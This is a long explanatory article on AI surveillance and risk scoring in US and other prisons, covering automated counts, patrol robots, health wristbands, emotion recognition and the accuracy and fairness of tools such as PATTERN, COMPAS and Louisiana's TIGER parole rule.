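The cost figure looks high. Eleven counts a day in each of 23 prisons comes to about 92,000 counts a year, or $693 per count. If an officer's time costs $40 an hour, $693 would pay 52 officers to count for 20 minutes. The department's average headcount in 2025, including parole staff and office workers, was 3,614, or about 157 per prison across all shifts. The Oklahoma Department of Corrections' *FY 2027 Budget Hearing Presentation* (2026) also implies an annual payroll of about $356 million, so counting would take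 up 18% of it. Harpe may have included other costs, such as halting work and classes during counts, but he gave no breakdown in the interview.

Sergeant Bryan Duke, who works at a minimum-security prison in Oklahoma, told reporters that a count takes 15 to 20 minutes and that he prefers to do it on paper because he physically counts everyone. The story, HPPR's *As Oklahoma prisons embrace AI, critics warn of risks* (2025), describes three counts during the day and one an hour after lights out. At night, the officer who counts may also be the only person who checks whether prisoners are breathing. If cameras replaced the count, the prison would need another way to check this.

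A count also has to be exact. Duke's prison holds 825 people. If cameras identified 99.5% of them correctly at each count, staff would have to look for about four people every time, or 45 a day. That might still save work, since finding four people is quicker than counting 825. It would be more dangerous if the software mistook one man for another and reported everyone present after someone had escaped.

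Oklahoma doesn't appear to have automated any counts. Its January 2026 budget presentation lists two related projects for the current year: body cameras with facial recognition and AI, and tablets on which officers report live counts. Officers with tablets still do the counting themselves. The department had 713 funded but unfilled positions, which is a good reason to save officers' time even if the $64 million figure is wrong.

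Harpe suggested that the cameras could also show who was talking to whom, reveal hidden objects and help prevent suicide, and HPPR reports that he believed they could eventually gather data on gang membership. He left the department at the end of September 2025 to become chief product officer at LEO Technologies. Six months before announcing the new job, he had authorised the company's $1.017 million contract to monitor calls, according to HPPR's *Former Oklahoma corrections director approved million dollar deal with AI Company* (2025). State law bars officials who award a privatization contract from joining the contractor within a year. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and Harpe did not respond to requests for comment. The episode is a good reason to want figures on automated counts from someone other than the official promoting them, though it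 is not evidence against the counts themselves.

### Robots and drones

In October 2024, Cobb County, Georgia, began a free 90-day trial of three wheeled robots at its jail. The robots, made by DEKA Research and Development, are nearly six feet tall and carry all-round cameras, night vision, heat sensors and two-way audio. They were to spend half their time outside the building and half patrolling selected housing units, where a recorded voice would tell people to stand back, according to WABE's *Cobb County Sheriff's Office testing 'jailbots' in pilot program* (2024). WABE reports that the robots can also run headcounts and detect whether someone needs medical help.

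Roebuck notes in *Meet the nearly 6-foot tall robots patrolling a Ga. jail* that the robots can drive themselves but have a live operator. They therefore move the officer from the corridor to a screen, which may be safer and may let one person cover more ground. But the robots are built only to watch and talk, so they can't open a door or start resuscitation as an officer on foot could. Terrica Ganzy, who directs the Southern Center for Human Rights, told WABE that a jail's need for robots suggests it isn't already doing what is necessary to protect people. Ganzy also asked who could see the footage and whether anyone was storing it.

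Sheriff Craig Owens planned to decide after the trial whether to keep the robots. No results appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the robots found any emergencies or caused more work than they saved.

Patrol robots have done poorly elsewhere. Police in Dublin, Ohio, kept one in a parking garage for nearly ten months, at a cost of about $67,548. Particle.news' *Dublin, Ohio Retires Autonomous 'DubBot' After Failing to Produce Any Arrests* reports that it led to no arrests or tickets and detected no incident that needed an officer. The robot may have deterred some crime, which those figures would not show. According to 404 Media's *The roboguard revolution is short circuiting*, Salem, Oregon, also dropped its garage robots after three months, and complaints about the garage then fell sharply. It is unclear whether other measures explain the fall. A robot would have more to find in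 a jail, which has more emergencies than a garage, but jails already have fixed cameras.

More capable machines are still hypothetical. Delinia Lewis, an associate warden in California, told The Marshall Project that she hopes robots will one day deliver medicine and meals and search packages for fentanyl. She said she is forming a business to make them.

The sheriff's office in Fulton County, Georgia, is introducing a Flock Safety drone to improve security at its main jail and keep contraband out, according to Axios' *Fulton sheriff's office deploys drone to patrol for contraband* (2026).

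### Wristbands in Fulton County

The same jail had already tried wearable sensors. Lashawn Thompson, 35, was found dead in its psychiatric wing, his body covered in bed bugs. In April 2023, after his death drew wide attention, county commissioners gave the sheriff more than $5 million in emergency funding, including $2.1 million for wristbands from Talitrix, a Georgia company, to track people's heart rate, blood pressure and location.

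The software sends an alert to a dashboard when a reading crosses a set limit. It can also record how long a person spends in a cell and is supposed to keep chosen prisoners apart. The company's chief executive says in *This Surveillance System Tracks Inmates Down to Their Heart Rate* that the wristband locks in place and alerts staff within 15 seconds if someone cuts it. According to a statement of work for the project, the devices were not certified as medical products. They could still have prompted a useful check on a prisoner, but a normal reading would have been a poor reason to skip one.

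The rollout failed before anyone could learn much about the alerts. Only 16 people at the main jail were wearing the bands, out of 500 promised, according to WSB Radio. Talitrix blamed the delay on staffing and conditions at the jail, although the bands were sold partly as a remedy for staff shortages. According to 11Alive, Commissioner Bob Ellis said that five people had died after July, when the county had expected the system to be working, and that they would presumably have been wearing the devices. He was complaining that the contractor hadn't delivered, and his remark doesn't show that the bands would have saved any of the five.

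In October 2023 the commissioners took back the $2.1 million, as reported in Axios' *This is a mess* (2023). The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Wristwatched* puts the county's total payment to Talitrix at $7.4 million. It also notes that the jail lacked a full-time healthcare provider at the time, which would have limited the usefulness of any medical alert from the sensors.

Other jails have kept buying monitoring devices. Cobb County introduced wrist trackers after three deaths in one month, two of them suicides, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC. The trackers show where people are in real time, which could reveal that a man hasn't left his cell all day, but not whether he is asleep or dying. The Marshall Project reports that jails in Colorado, Alabama and Arizona have begun using tools that monitor bodily signs, and that the sheriff in Maricopa County, Arizona, wants to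 buy some.

### Do faster alarms save lives?

There is a good argument that sensors could save lives. If officers pass a cell every 30 minutes, the next check comes an average of 15 minutes after a suicide attempt that starts at a random moment. If the person waits until an officer has just passed, the gap is nearly 30 minutes. Hanging can cause brain damage within about four minutes. An alarm after one minute would leave time for a rescue, provided an officer was close enough to get into the cell quickly.

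Staff are therefore the main limit on what an alarm can achieve. Bobby Cleveland, who leads an association of Oklahoma corrections staff, responded to the state's plans by asking, "Who's going to look at those cameras?" With automatic alerts, nobody has to watch every screen, but officers still have to respond, and false alarms take up their time. In a jail with 500 cameras, one false alarm per camera per day would mean an alarm roughly every three minutes, and officers would soon learn to ignore them.

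None of the American agencies described here appears to have published a count of false alarms, a comparison of deaths, or response times from before and after it installed such a system. Response times and false alarms would cost little to measure. Staff could stage falls and collapses in different cells, by day and by night, and record how long the software took to raise an alarm and how long an officer took to arrive. They could count false alarms from the system's log, as long as officers noted what they found each time.

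Deaths are much harder to study because they are rare in any one place. At the 2025 rate of self-inflicted deaths in England and Wales, a prison of 1,000 people has about one a year. If cameras halved suicides, researchers would need roughly 100 prisons of that size, half of them with cameras, for a good chance of detecting the effect within a year. A national prison service could run a trial that large. If a single county jail buys cameras and then has a year without a suicide, the result may be due to chance.

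### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software estimates what people feel from their face, voice or posture. Its results are harder to check than those of software that detects fights, because a reviewer can see a fight on video but has to infer anger, often with no better evidence than the software used.

In October 2026, Russia's Federal Penitentiary Service (FSIN) was considering a proposal to use AI to analyse prisoners' conversations, and the algorithms could look for signs of aggression, according to Radio Svoboda's *Во ФСИН предложили использовать ИИ для анализа разговоров заключённых*. The proposal has no results to assess. Such a tool could analyse words, tone of voice or both. *ФСИН предложила новый порядок звонков по телефону для заключенных в колониях* (Мамонова, 2026) describes a separate draft rule that would let software translate prisoners' foreign-language calls, for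 which the service now brings in an interpreter.

Russia is also expanding the data available to such systems. Kommersant's *ФСИН будет собирать биометрию участников уголовного процесса без их согласия* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill in September 2026 that would let the prison service collect biometrics without consent, and that parliament's security committee has approved it.

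In the United States, a House of Representatives panel asked the Justice Department to study AI analysis of prison calls, including tone of voice, and prisoners' advocates and families raised concerns about accuracy and bias, according to IAPP's *DOJ to study use of AI in analyzing prison phone calls*. Supporters replied that the technology helps law enforcement and doesn't target any race or gender. A tool that doesn't target a group can still misread its members more often, for instance if its training data contain few speakers of their dialect.

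The scientific evidence for reading emotions this way is weak. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the times they are angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Voices carry some information about emotion, particularly how agitated the speaker is. But researchers have often tested voice systems on actors performing one clear emotion at a time, and accuracy tends to fall on ordinary speech. Calls from jail are harder still, because the caller may be shouting over the noise of the cell block.

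Predicting aggression also requires inferring an act from an emotion, and the evidence for that step is weaker still. Suppose software recognises anger perfectly, callers sound angry in 80% of the calls that precede an assault and in 10% of all other calls, and one call in 1,000 precedes an assault. Fewer than 1% of the angry calls would then lead to an assault. The rest would come from people angry about other things, such as a dispute with a landlord or another postponed hearing.

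Harpe's idea that cameras could identify prisoners with mental health problems has the same weakness. A withdrawn man who stays on his bunk may be depressed, tired or avoiding someone. As with flagged calls about suicide, a nurse's visit would be a reasonable response to an alert, but isolation would be harmful, so an operator should rule out isolation before switching the software on.

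## How risk scores are built and how well they predict

A risk score estimates what a person may do over the next few years, whereas a flag from a camera or phone line concerns something that may be happening now. The scoring method is much older than modern AI. Illinois parole officials were adding up points for prisoners in the 1930s, and many of today's scores are still calculated that way, but by computer and with more data.

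The US federal prison system uses a score called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to carry out the First Step Act of 2018, which lets many federal prisoners earn an earlier move out of prison. The Act also required the Justice Department to test its tool every year and publish the results, so outsiders know more about PATTERN than about most other risk scores.

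### From old records to a score

Developers first choose an outcome to predict. PATTERN predicts two. "General recidivism" means any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, counting arrests for drunk driving but not for other traffic offences. "Violent recidivism" means an arrest for a violent offence in the same period.

They then gather the records of people whose outcomes they already know. PATTERN's developers used 222,970 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015, according to Hamilton (2022), in *Tailoring to a mandate*. A statistical model estimates how strongly each recorded fact goes with the outcome. A common choice is logistic regression:

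log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of rearrest, each x is a fact such as age, and each b is that fact's weight in the model. Developers often convert the weights to whole-number points, which staff can add up and prisoners can check.

PATTERN has 15 items and four scales, because men and women each get a general and a violent score. The men's general scale, as set out in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), works like this:

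| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 35 if under 26, falling in steps of 7 to 0 if over 60 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 |
| Past escapes | 0 to 9 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 |
| Current violent offence | 0 or 5 |
| Sex offence | 0 or 2 |
| Misconduct in prison (three items) | 0 to 9 |
| Refusing to pay restitution or support | 0 or 2 |
| Education | 0 to −2 |
| Drug treatment completed, or no need for it | 0 to −6 |
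| Programmes completed | 0 to −12 |
| Work training completed | 0 to −2 |

Age and criminal history supply up to 75 of the 109 possible points. The last step is to set cut-offs. A man with 5 points or fewer is "minimum" risk, 6 to 39 is "low", 40 to 54 is "medium" and 55 or more is "high". The data don't determine where the cut-offs should be. The attorney general moved them for the general scales in April 2022, which reduced the racial gap in who was placed in the higher categories.

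A hypothetical 28-year-old man has a high school diploma, a moderate criminal record, an untreated drug problem and no history of violence, escape or misconduct. He gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his record, and loses 2 for the diploma. His total of 42 puts him in the medium category. Completing one qualifying course would take off 3 points and turning 30 would take off 7. Either would make him low risk.

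A birthday may well lower a prisoner's risk score before a programme does. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, found in its January 2026 report *Federal Prisons* that only ten programmes and one other activity lower a person's score. It also read 16 prisoners' files and found that ten had waited more than two years for at least one programme.

### What a category is worth

Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they are in the minimum or low category on both scales and their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. Over twelve 30-day periods, the higher rate gives 180 days of credit instead of 120. The credits bring forward the start of supervised release, or a move to a halfway house or home confinement. People in the medium and high categories also have to petition the warden before they can use their credits, so being three points over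 the low cut-off could considerably delay the invented man's move out of prison.

At the end of 2024, 55% of the 141,209 federal prisoners with a PATTERN score were in the minimum or low risk category, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026). The share was 83% for women and 53% for men. About race, the report shows that 59% of Black prisoners were in the medium or high categories, compared with 35% of white prisoners.

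People in the correct risk category can still get the wrong release date. GAO found that staff missed the prison bureau's 28-day deadline for about a quarter of first risk assessments, and warned that late assessments can delay when people start earning credits at the higher rate. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), an article on an advocacy site, quotes GAO's finding that for 71% of 29,934 eligible people, the bureau failed to apply all the credits they had earned towards a halfway house or home confinement. BOP Reform's *At Lompoc, which days count before someone arrives?* (2026) reports that a federal judge recently ordered the bureau to recalculate the credits of a man at Lompoc prison in California, in a dispute over the 19 months between his sentencing and his arrival there. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the credits.

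### How accurately PATTERN ranks people

The usual measure of how well a risk score predicts rearrest is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen released person who was later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

For general recidivism, PATTERN's AUC is 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women. This means that when one person who reoffended is compared with one who didn't, PATTERN gives the reoffender the higher score a little more than three times in four. For violent recidivism, the AUC is 0.770 for men and 0.745 for women. These figures come from the National Institute of Justice's August 2024 review, which was still the latest official test when GAO reported in January 2026. The researchers studied 40,293 people released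 in the year to September 2019. PATTERN didn't exist for most of that year, so they calculated the scores afterwards from old records.

The categories also separate people fairly well. The share of men rearrested or returned to prison within three years was 10% for those rated minimum risk, 31% for low risk, 59% for medium risk and 78% for high risk.

In the next table, a medium or high category counts as a prediction of rearrest. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who had been placed in the medium or high category. The table leaves out Asian women, who numbered only 96.

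| Group, general scale | AUC | Rearrested or returned | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 0.775 | 47% | 68% | 29% |
| White men | 0.799 | 43% | 72% | 19% |
| Black men | 0.753 | 50% | 66% | 41% |
| Hispanic men | 0.768 | 42% | 66% | 23% |
| Native American men | 0.734 | 72% | 83% | 41% |
| Asian men | 0.860 | 28% | 67% | 12% |
| All women | 0.776 | 31% | 61% | 11% |
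| White women | 0.775 | 34% | 63% | 11% |
| Black women | 0.783 | 27% | 54% | 13% |
| Hispanic women | 0.759 | 28% | 57% | 9% |
| Native American women | 0.732 | 55% | 80% | 11% |

Many of the pairs of people compared in calculating PATTERN's AUC are easy to rank, such as a 64-year-old with one conviction and a 22-year-old with a dozen. PATTERN is much less useful than its AUC suggests when an official has to choose between two 28-year-old men with similar records.

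A scale with a good AUC can also have low precision when the outcome is rare. The violent scale ranks men about as well as the general one, but only 32% of the men it placed in the medium or high category were arrested for violence. For women, the figure was 18%, and the scale missed 76% of the women who were arrested for violence.

The AUC measures only the order of the scores, so adding 20 points to every Black woman's PATTERN score would not change the AUC among Black women. PATTERN makes a smaller error of this kind. Its AUC is slightly higher for Black women than for white women, yet a Black woman was about 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested than a white woman with the same score. The tool put 21% of Black women and 20% of white women in the medium or high category, although fewer Black women were rearrested.

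The general scale also overstates the risk of Black men by 6.6 points and Hispanic men by 4.3 points relative to white men, and understates the risk of Native American men by 12.5 points. The violent scale understates the risk of Black men, who were 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score. The National Institute of Justice calls these racial disparities its leading concern about PATTERN and has not found a fix.

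### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

PATTERN predicts whether someone will be arrested or returned to federal custody, not whether they will commit a crime. Many people who commit crimes are never caught. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of reported violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Police also arrest innocent people, and PATTERN counts an arrest even if prosecutors drop the case. People can be returned to federal custody for breaking a supervision rule, such as by missing an appointment, without committing a new crime.

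This matters more when the errors are uneven across groups. Suppose that 40% of the people released to each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, and that police arrest half of these offenders in one neighbourhood and three quarters in the other. The recorded rates will be 20% and 30%. A model trained on these arrests will rate the second group's risk 50% higher than the first's, and it will appear accurate when tested against later arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, PATTERN overstates the risk of Black men by more than 6.6 points.

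Convictions would be a somewhat better outcome to predict than arrests, since they exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. But they still depend on whom the police arrest and on plea bargains. In September 2023, the prison bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data. More than two years later, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether the researchers could get and use the data.

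### How scores age

PATTERN was built on data from people who left prison between 2009 and 2015, and staff now apply it to people who will leave in 2027. If arrests of released men fell by a quarter at every risk level between those periods, the ranking and the AUC would barely change, but the medium category's actual chance of rearrest would be 44%, not 59%.

The tool already shows signs of drift. It overstated Black women's risk by 6.9 points among those released in 2018 and by 7.9 points among those released in 2019, and the overstatement also grew for Black men. Changes in whom police arrest may explain part of this, though the researchers found that the tool had overstated Black women's risk from the beginning. The next group they study left prison around the start of the pandemic, which disrupted both policing and early release, so its results will be hard to interpret.

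The score can also change the behaviour it measures. In 2012, a man who signed up for a parenting course was probably keener than most to stay out of trouble. Now that taking a course can lead to earlier release, less motivated men have a reason to sign up too, so completing one may be a weaker sign that a man will stay out of trouble. It will still lower his score by the same number of points until someone refits the model.

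Smaller mismatches also occur. For example, when researchers tested the education item, they counted people on a waiting list for classes as not enrolled, while the prison bureau counts them as enrolled. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how consultants rebuilt PATTERN with corrected data after an earlier review found discrepancies in the measures behind its first versions. By then, prisons had been using the faulty versions for nearly two years. Outsiders learned of the errors because the law required a public review.

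### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about risk scores began in 2016 over a commercial tool called COMPAS. ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested over the next two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the tool was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different ways. Among people who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

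Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with high scores were later rearrested at similar rates. Chouldechova checked both claims against ProPublica's data and found them roughly correct.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in assembling its data, which inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also made COMPAS look more precise than it was, but it hardly affected the false positive rates, which were ProPublica's main complaint.

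### Why the fairness measures conflict

A short calculation shows how both sides could be right. Take a group with base rate p, the share who reoffend. The tool gives a high score to a share TPR of them, its detection rate. A share PPV of all high scores prove correct, which is its precision. In a group of N people, the correct high scores number N × p × TPR. For every correct high score there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false ones by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

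FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Now give two groups of 1,000 people the same precision, 60%, and the same detection rate, 70%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high scores | 350 | 210 |
| All high scores | 583 | 350 |
| False high scores | 233 | 140 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

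The tool treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's standard but very differently by ProPublica's. In the Broward data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both figures are probably too high because of the data error, but the two standards conflict whenever the groups' rates differ.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version of this result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions. A given score should correspond to the same reoffending rate in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. No method can meet all three conditions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The proof also applies to parole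 boards that estimate these probabilities without a computer.

So a gap in false positive rates doesn't by itself show that a tool misjudges one group. But the formula doesn't justify any particular tool, though people often use it that way. It takes the base rates as given, and if those reflect where police patrol, the data are at fault. The size of the gap also depends on how accurate the tool is. If precision and detection both rose to 90%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 4%.

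Unequal base rates don't fully explain the racial gaps in PATTERN's false positive rates. The rate is 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. If high scores were as precise for Black men as for white men, and the detection rate for Black men stayed the same, their false positive rate would be about 30% by the formula. By this estimate, lower precision accounts for about half of the gap. Among women, unequal base rates explain none of the gap. White women had the higher rearrest rate and so should have had the higher false positive rate, but Black women's was higher.

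An agency could also choose to equalise the false positive rates. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS did this while keeping its precision equal across the two groups, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested. She found it more promising to let precision differ slightly, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. PATTERN already has separate cut-offs for men and women. Separate cut-offs by race would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

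### Scores against human judgement

An imperfect score may still predict more accurately than an official deciding alone. Chouldechova notes that a large literature finds statistical tools more accurate than professional judgement. That research dates back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 and includes a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. In the review, statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and professionals were clearly more accurate in only a few studies.

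Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) seemed to show that ordinary people could predict rearrest as well as COMPAS. They gave volunteers recruited online short descriptions of defendants from the Broward data and asked who would be rearrested. By majority vote, the volunteers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, which a parole board member seldom does. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment without this feedback and with reoffending as rare as it often is in practice. The volunteers did much worse, and in one test their accuracy fell to about 60% while the algorithm's reached nearly 90%. That gap slightly overstates the algorithm's skill, because when few people reoffend, anyone can score well by predicting that nobody will. The volunteers' main error was predicting far too much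 crime.

Studies of real parole decisions are more informative than studies of volunteers. Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus (2024) trained a model on people New York's parole board had released, then used it to rank everyone the board had considered. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate among those it released. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows what the people the board turned down would have done if released, and the board may have noticed something at the hearing that wasn't in the data. Laqueur and Copus tried several ways to allow for this, and their estimate is cautious, but only an experiment could remove the doubt.

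Officials who override a risk score do worse, on average, than the score would have. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used information it lacked. An agency that banned overrides would prevent many worse decisions but lose the improvements those judges made.

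### Short lists and complex models

More complex models have added little accuracy. Dressel and Farid matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which draws on up to 137 pieces of information, with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Jiaming Zeng, Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin (2017) tested short checklists that add up points on 33,796 people released from prisons in 15 states, and found them about as accurate as the best machine-learning methods of the time. Caroline Wang and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with newer methods in Florida and Kentucky. They also found that models trained in one place were less accurate in the other, so a county that buys a tool built elsewhere should test it on its own records first.

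The likely reason is that prison files don't contain much of what decides the outcome. Two men with identical records may fare differently because one has a cousin who offers him a job. A language model could read the notes in a case file along with the numbers, and might find something useful in them. But its result would also be influenced by the opinions of whoever wrote the notes, and nobody could check it by hand. Until someone shows a real gain in accuracy, a short list is the better choice for custody decisions, because a prisoner can find a wrong entry and show what the total should have been.

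### Whether to score at all

The best argument for scoring is that it could get many people out of prison sooner. If the New York estimate is even half right, the board's unaided judgement was keeping many people locked up with no gain in safety. A published score can also be checked. Researchers could measure how PATTERN treats Black women because it applies the same formula to everyone, whereas case managers' hunches would leave no comparable record. Scores can also record changes in a person's risk. Men who dropped to a lower PATTERN category during their sentence had a rearrest rate of 35%, compared with 47% for those who stayed in the same category and 65% for those who moved to a higher one. This doesn't prove that the courses worked, since motivated men may have taken more of them, and about a third of the average fall in men's general scores came from getting older.

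One objection to risk scores is that they depend partly on things people can't help. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, but PATTERN adds up to 35 points for it, almost as many as for the longest criminal record. Of the roughly 18,700 men in the 2019 group who were not arrested for three years, about 5,400 had been in the medium or high risk category, and they had no way to prove at the time that they would avoid arrest.

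PATTERN estimates how likely a man is to be rearrested after release. Officials also need to know whether another year in prison would make rearrest less likely, and PATTERN doesn't estimate that. For some people, prison may make rearrest more likely, for instance because they lose a job or a marriage. The harm from a false positive therefore depends on how officials use the score. If a high score gets a man a place on a drug course he didn't need, the error wastes some money. Under a law like Louisiana's, which makes a low score a condition of parole, the same error can keep him in prison.

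## How a score decides parole, security level or immigration custody

Under a Louisiana law that took effect in August 2024, prisoners must pass a risk-score test to get a parole hearing. Previously, the score was one piece of evidence before the parole board. Michigan is trying out a new score for setting prison security levels. ICE has scored the people it arrests since 2013 to help decide whether to detain them. How much a score affects someone's life depends on whether officials can depart from it and whether the person learns enough to object.

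| | Parole in Louisiana | Security level in Michigan | Custody decisions by ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Whether the board can consider early release | Movement, supervision, and access to work and classes | Detention until an immigration judge hears the case |
| Does the score bind? | Yes, if it is moderate or high | Not announced | Not on paper |
| Who can override it? | Nobody | Not announced | An ICE officer or supervisor |
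| What the person learns | A letter says they are ineligible | Not announced | A form says ICE will detain them, but omits the risk level |

### Louisiana's parole rule

Calvin Alexander had a parole hearing scheduled for September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept his disciplinary record clean. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible, ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025. A computerised score had put him at moderate risk of reoffending, and under the new law the board can parole only people with a low-risk score.

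The score comes from a tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it about a decade ago, with a $1.75 million federal grant, to find out which prisoners most needed counselling, therapy and job training. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the riskiest prisoners were supposed to get the most help. Alexander now cannot ask for parole because of his moderate score, which might once have got him a place on a course.

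TIGER relies mostly on facts that a prisoner can't change. ProPublica lists his crimes, his work history, his age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole violations. After a 1994 conviction for drug possession, Alexander broke parole by drinking and staying out past curfew. Three decades later the violation still counted heavily against him, and nothing he did in prison could offset it. Under PATTERN, the federal score, he would have received no points for his age and might have had some taken off for his courses. Alexander, who can't read or write, dictated to a fellow prisoner that he had no idea how the score worked and that officials had told him he could do nothing to change it.

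Before the law, a prisoner could try to persuade the board that his score was wrong. Alonzo Allen did so in 2021. He had the same TIGER score as Alexander, a similar criminal history and two earlier parole revocations. His warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him nearly four years later, he was sober, driving a truck full-time and fully complying with his parole.

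Allen's success doesn't show that moderate scores are usually wrong. But suppose 40 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend. The board can't tell from the score which 40 will, but a warden who has watched a man for nine years might have some idea. The old board could try to pick out the other 60, but the law now excludes all 100 from parole.

Former board members told ProPublica that even when the board had discretion, some of their colleagues refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score. A prisoner's chances therefore depended partly on who sat on the panel that day. The new rule at least removes that element of luck.

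State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications were crowding out the most deserving ones. But the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, according to its own reports. Governor Jeff Landry objected to early release, which he considers an insult to victims, and the board's chair said the governor's reforms would improve public safety. The corrections department declined interviews and didn't answer questions about the tool.

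Supporters of Louisiana's law could have made a better argument by citing evidence that statistical tools usually predict reoffending more accurately than professionals do. That evidence supports releasing people with low scores as much as holding people with high ones. Yet the law denies a hearing to prisoners without a low score, while those with one get only a hearing, where the board can ignore the score and release requires a unanimous vote.

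The number of people paroled in Louisiana fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. TIGER accounts for only part of this drop. The law also introduced the unanimity requirement and lengthened the clean disciplinary record needed for parole, and Landry had appointed five new members to the seven-member board. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, or about 16 a month. If all of those hearings had ended in parole, the cancellations would explain roughly 60% of the drop. The count of cancelled hearings excludes people who never got a hearing date.

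A later ProPublica report cited Louisiana figures showing that 22.2% of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of people who served their full sentences. That makes it hard to blame parole for repeat offending. The gap suggests that the old board chose fairly well, but it doesn't prove that parole reduces crime, because the board selected the people it released.

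The rule may also be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that tying parole to a score that prisoners can't lower appears to do that. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prisoners, and civil rights lawyers expect the rule to harm them most because the score counts criminal history. The rule still appears to be in force. It will affect fewer people over time, but only because Louisiana has abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024.

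### Michigan's pilot

Michigan began using its new tool in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, according to Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026). The state sorts its general prison population into Levels I, II, IV and V (there is no Level III). Level I allows the most freedom and Level V the least, short of administrative segregation. A prisoner's level determines how freely he can move around and how closely staff watch him, and it affects whether he can train for a trade or take college courses.

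The corrections department developed the tool with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. In its announcement, reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the department promises ongoing reviews based on "real-time data". Until now, staff have collected the information on a schedule. A prisoner who has stayed out of trouble might move to a lower security level without waiting months for his next review, but one involved in a fight might move to a higher one within days, before anyone has worked out who started it.

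It is unclear whether the tool is AI. *Prisons Using AI to Predict When Incarcerated People Will Commit Future Crimes* (Wilkins, 2026) calls it an AI system, but *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, while the department doesn't apply the term to this tool. The tool could be a short checklist that a computer recalculates every night. The department hasn't published the inputs, so prisoners can't check the result whether or not it is AI.

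It also has not explained its main claim. Daily Press reports that the goal is to cut the risk of violence by 30%, but the announcement says only that the tool should predict violence about 30% more accurately. That could mean that its "dangerous" ratings would be right more often. For example, if 10% of the men the old system rated dangerous went on to attack someone, the figure might be 13% for those the new tool rates dangerous. It could also mean that the tool identifies 30% more of the attackers in advance, or that it ranks prisoners better by some statistical measure.

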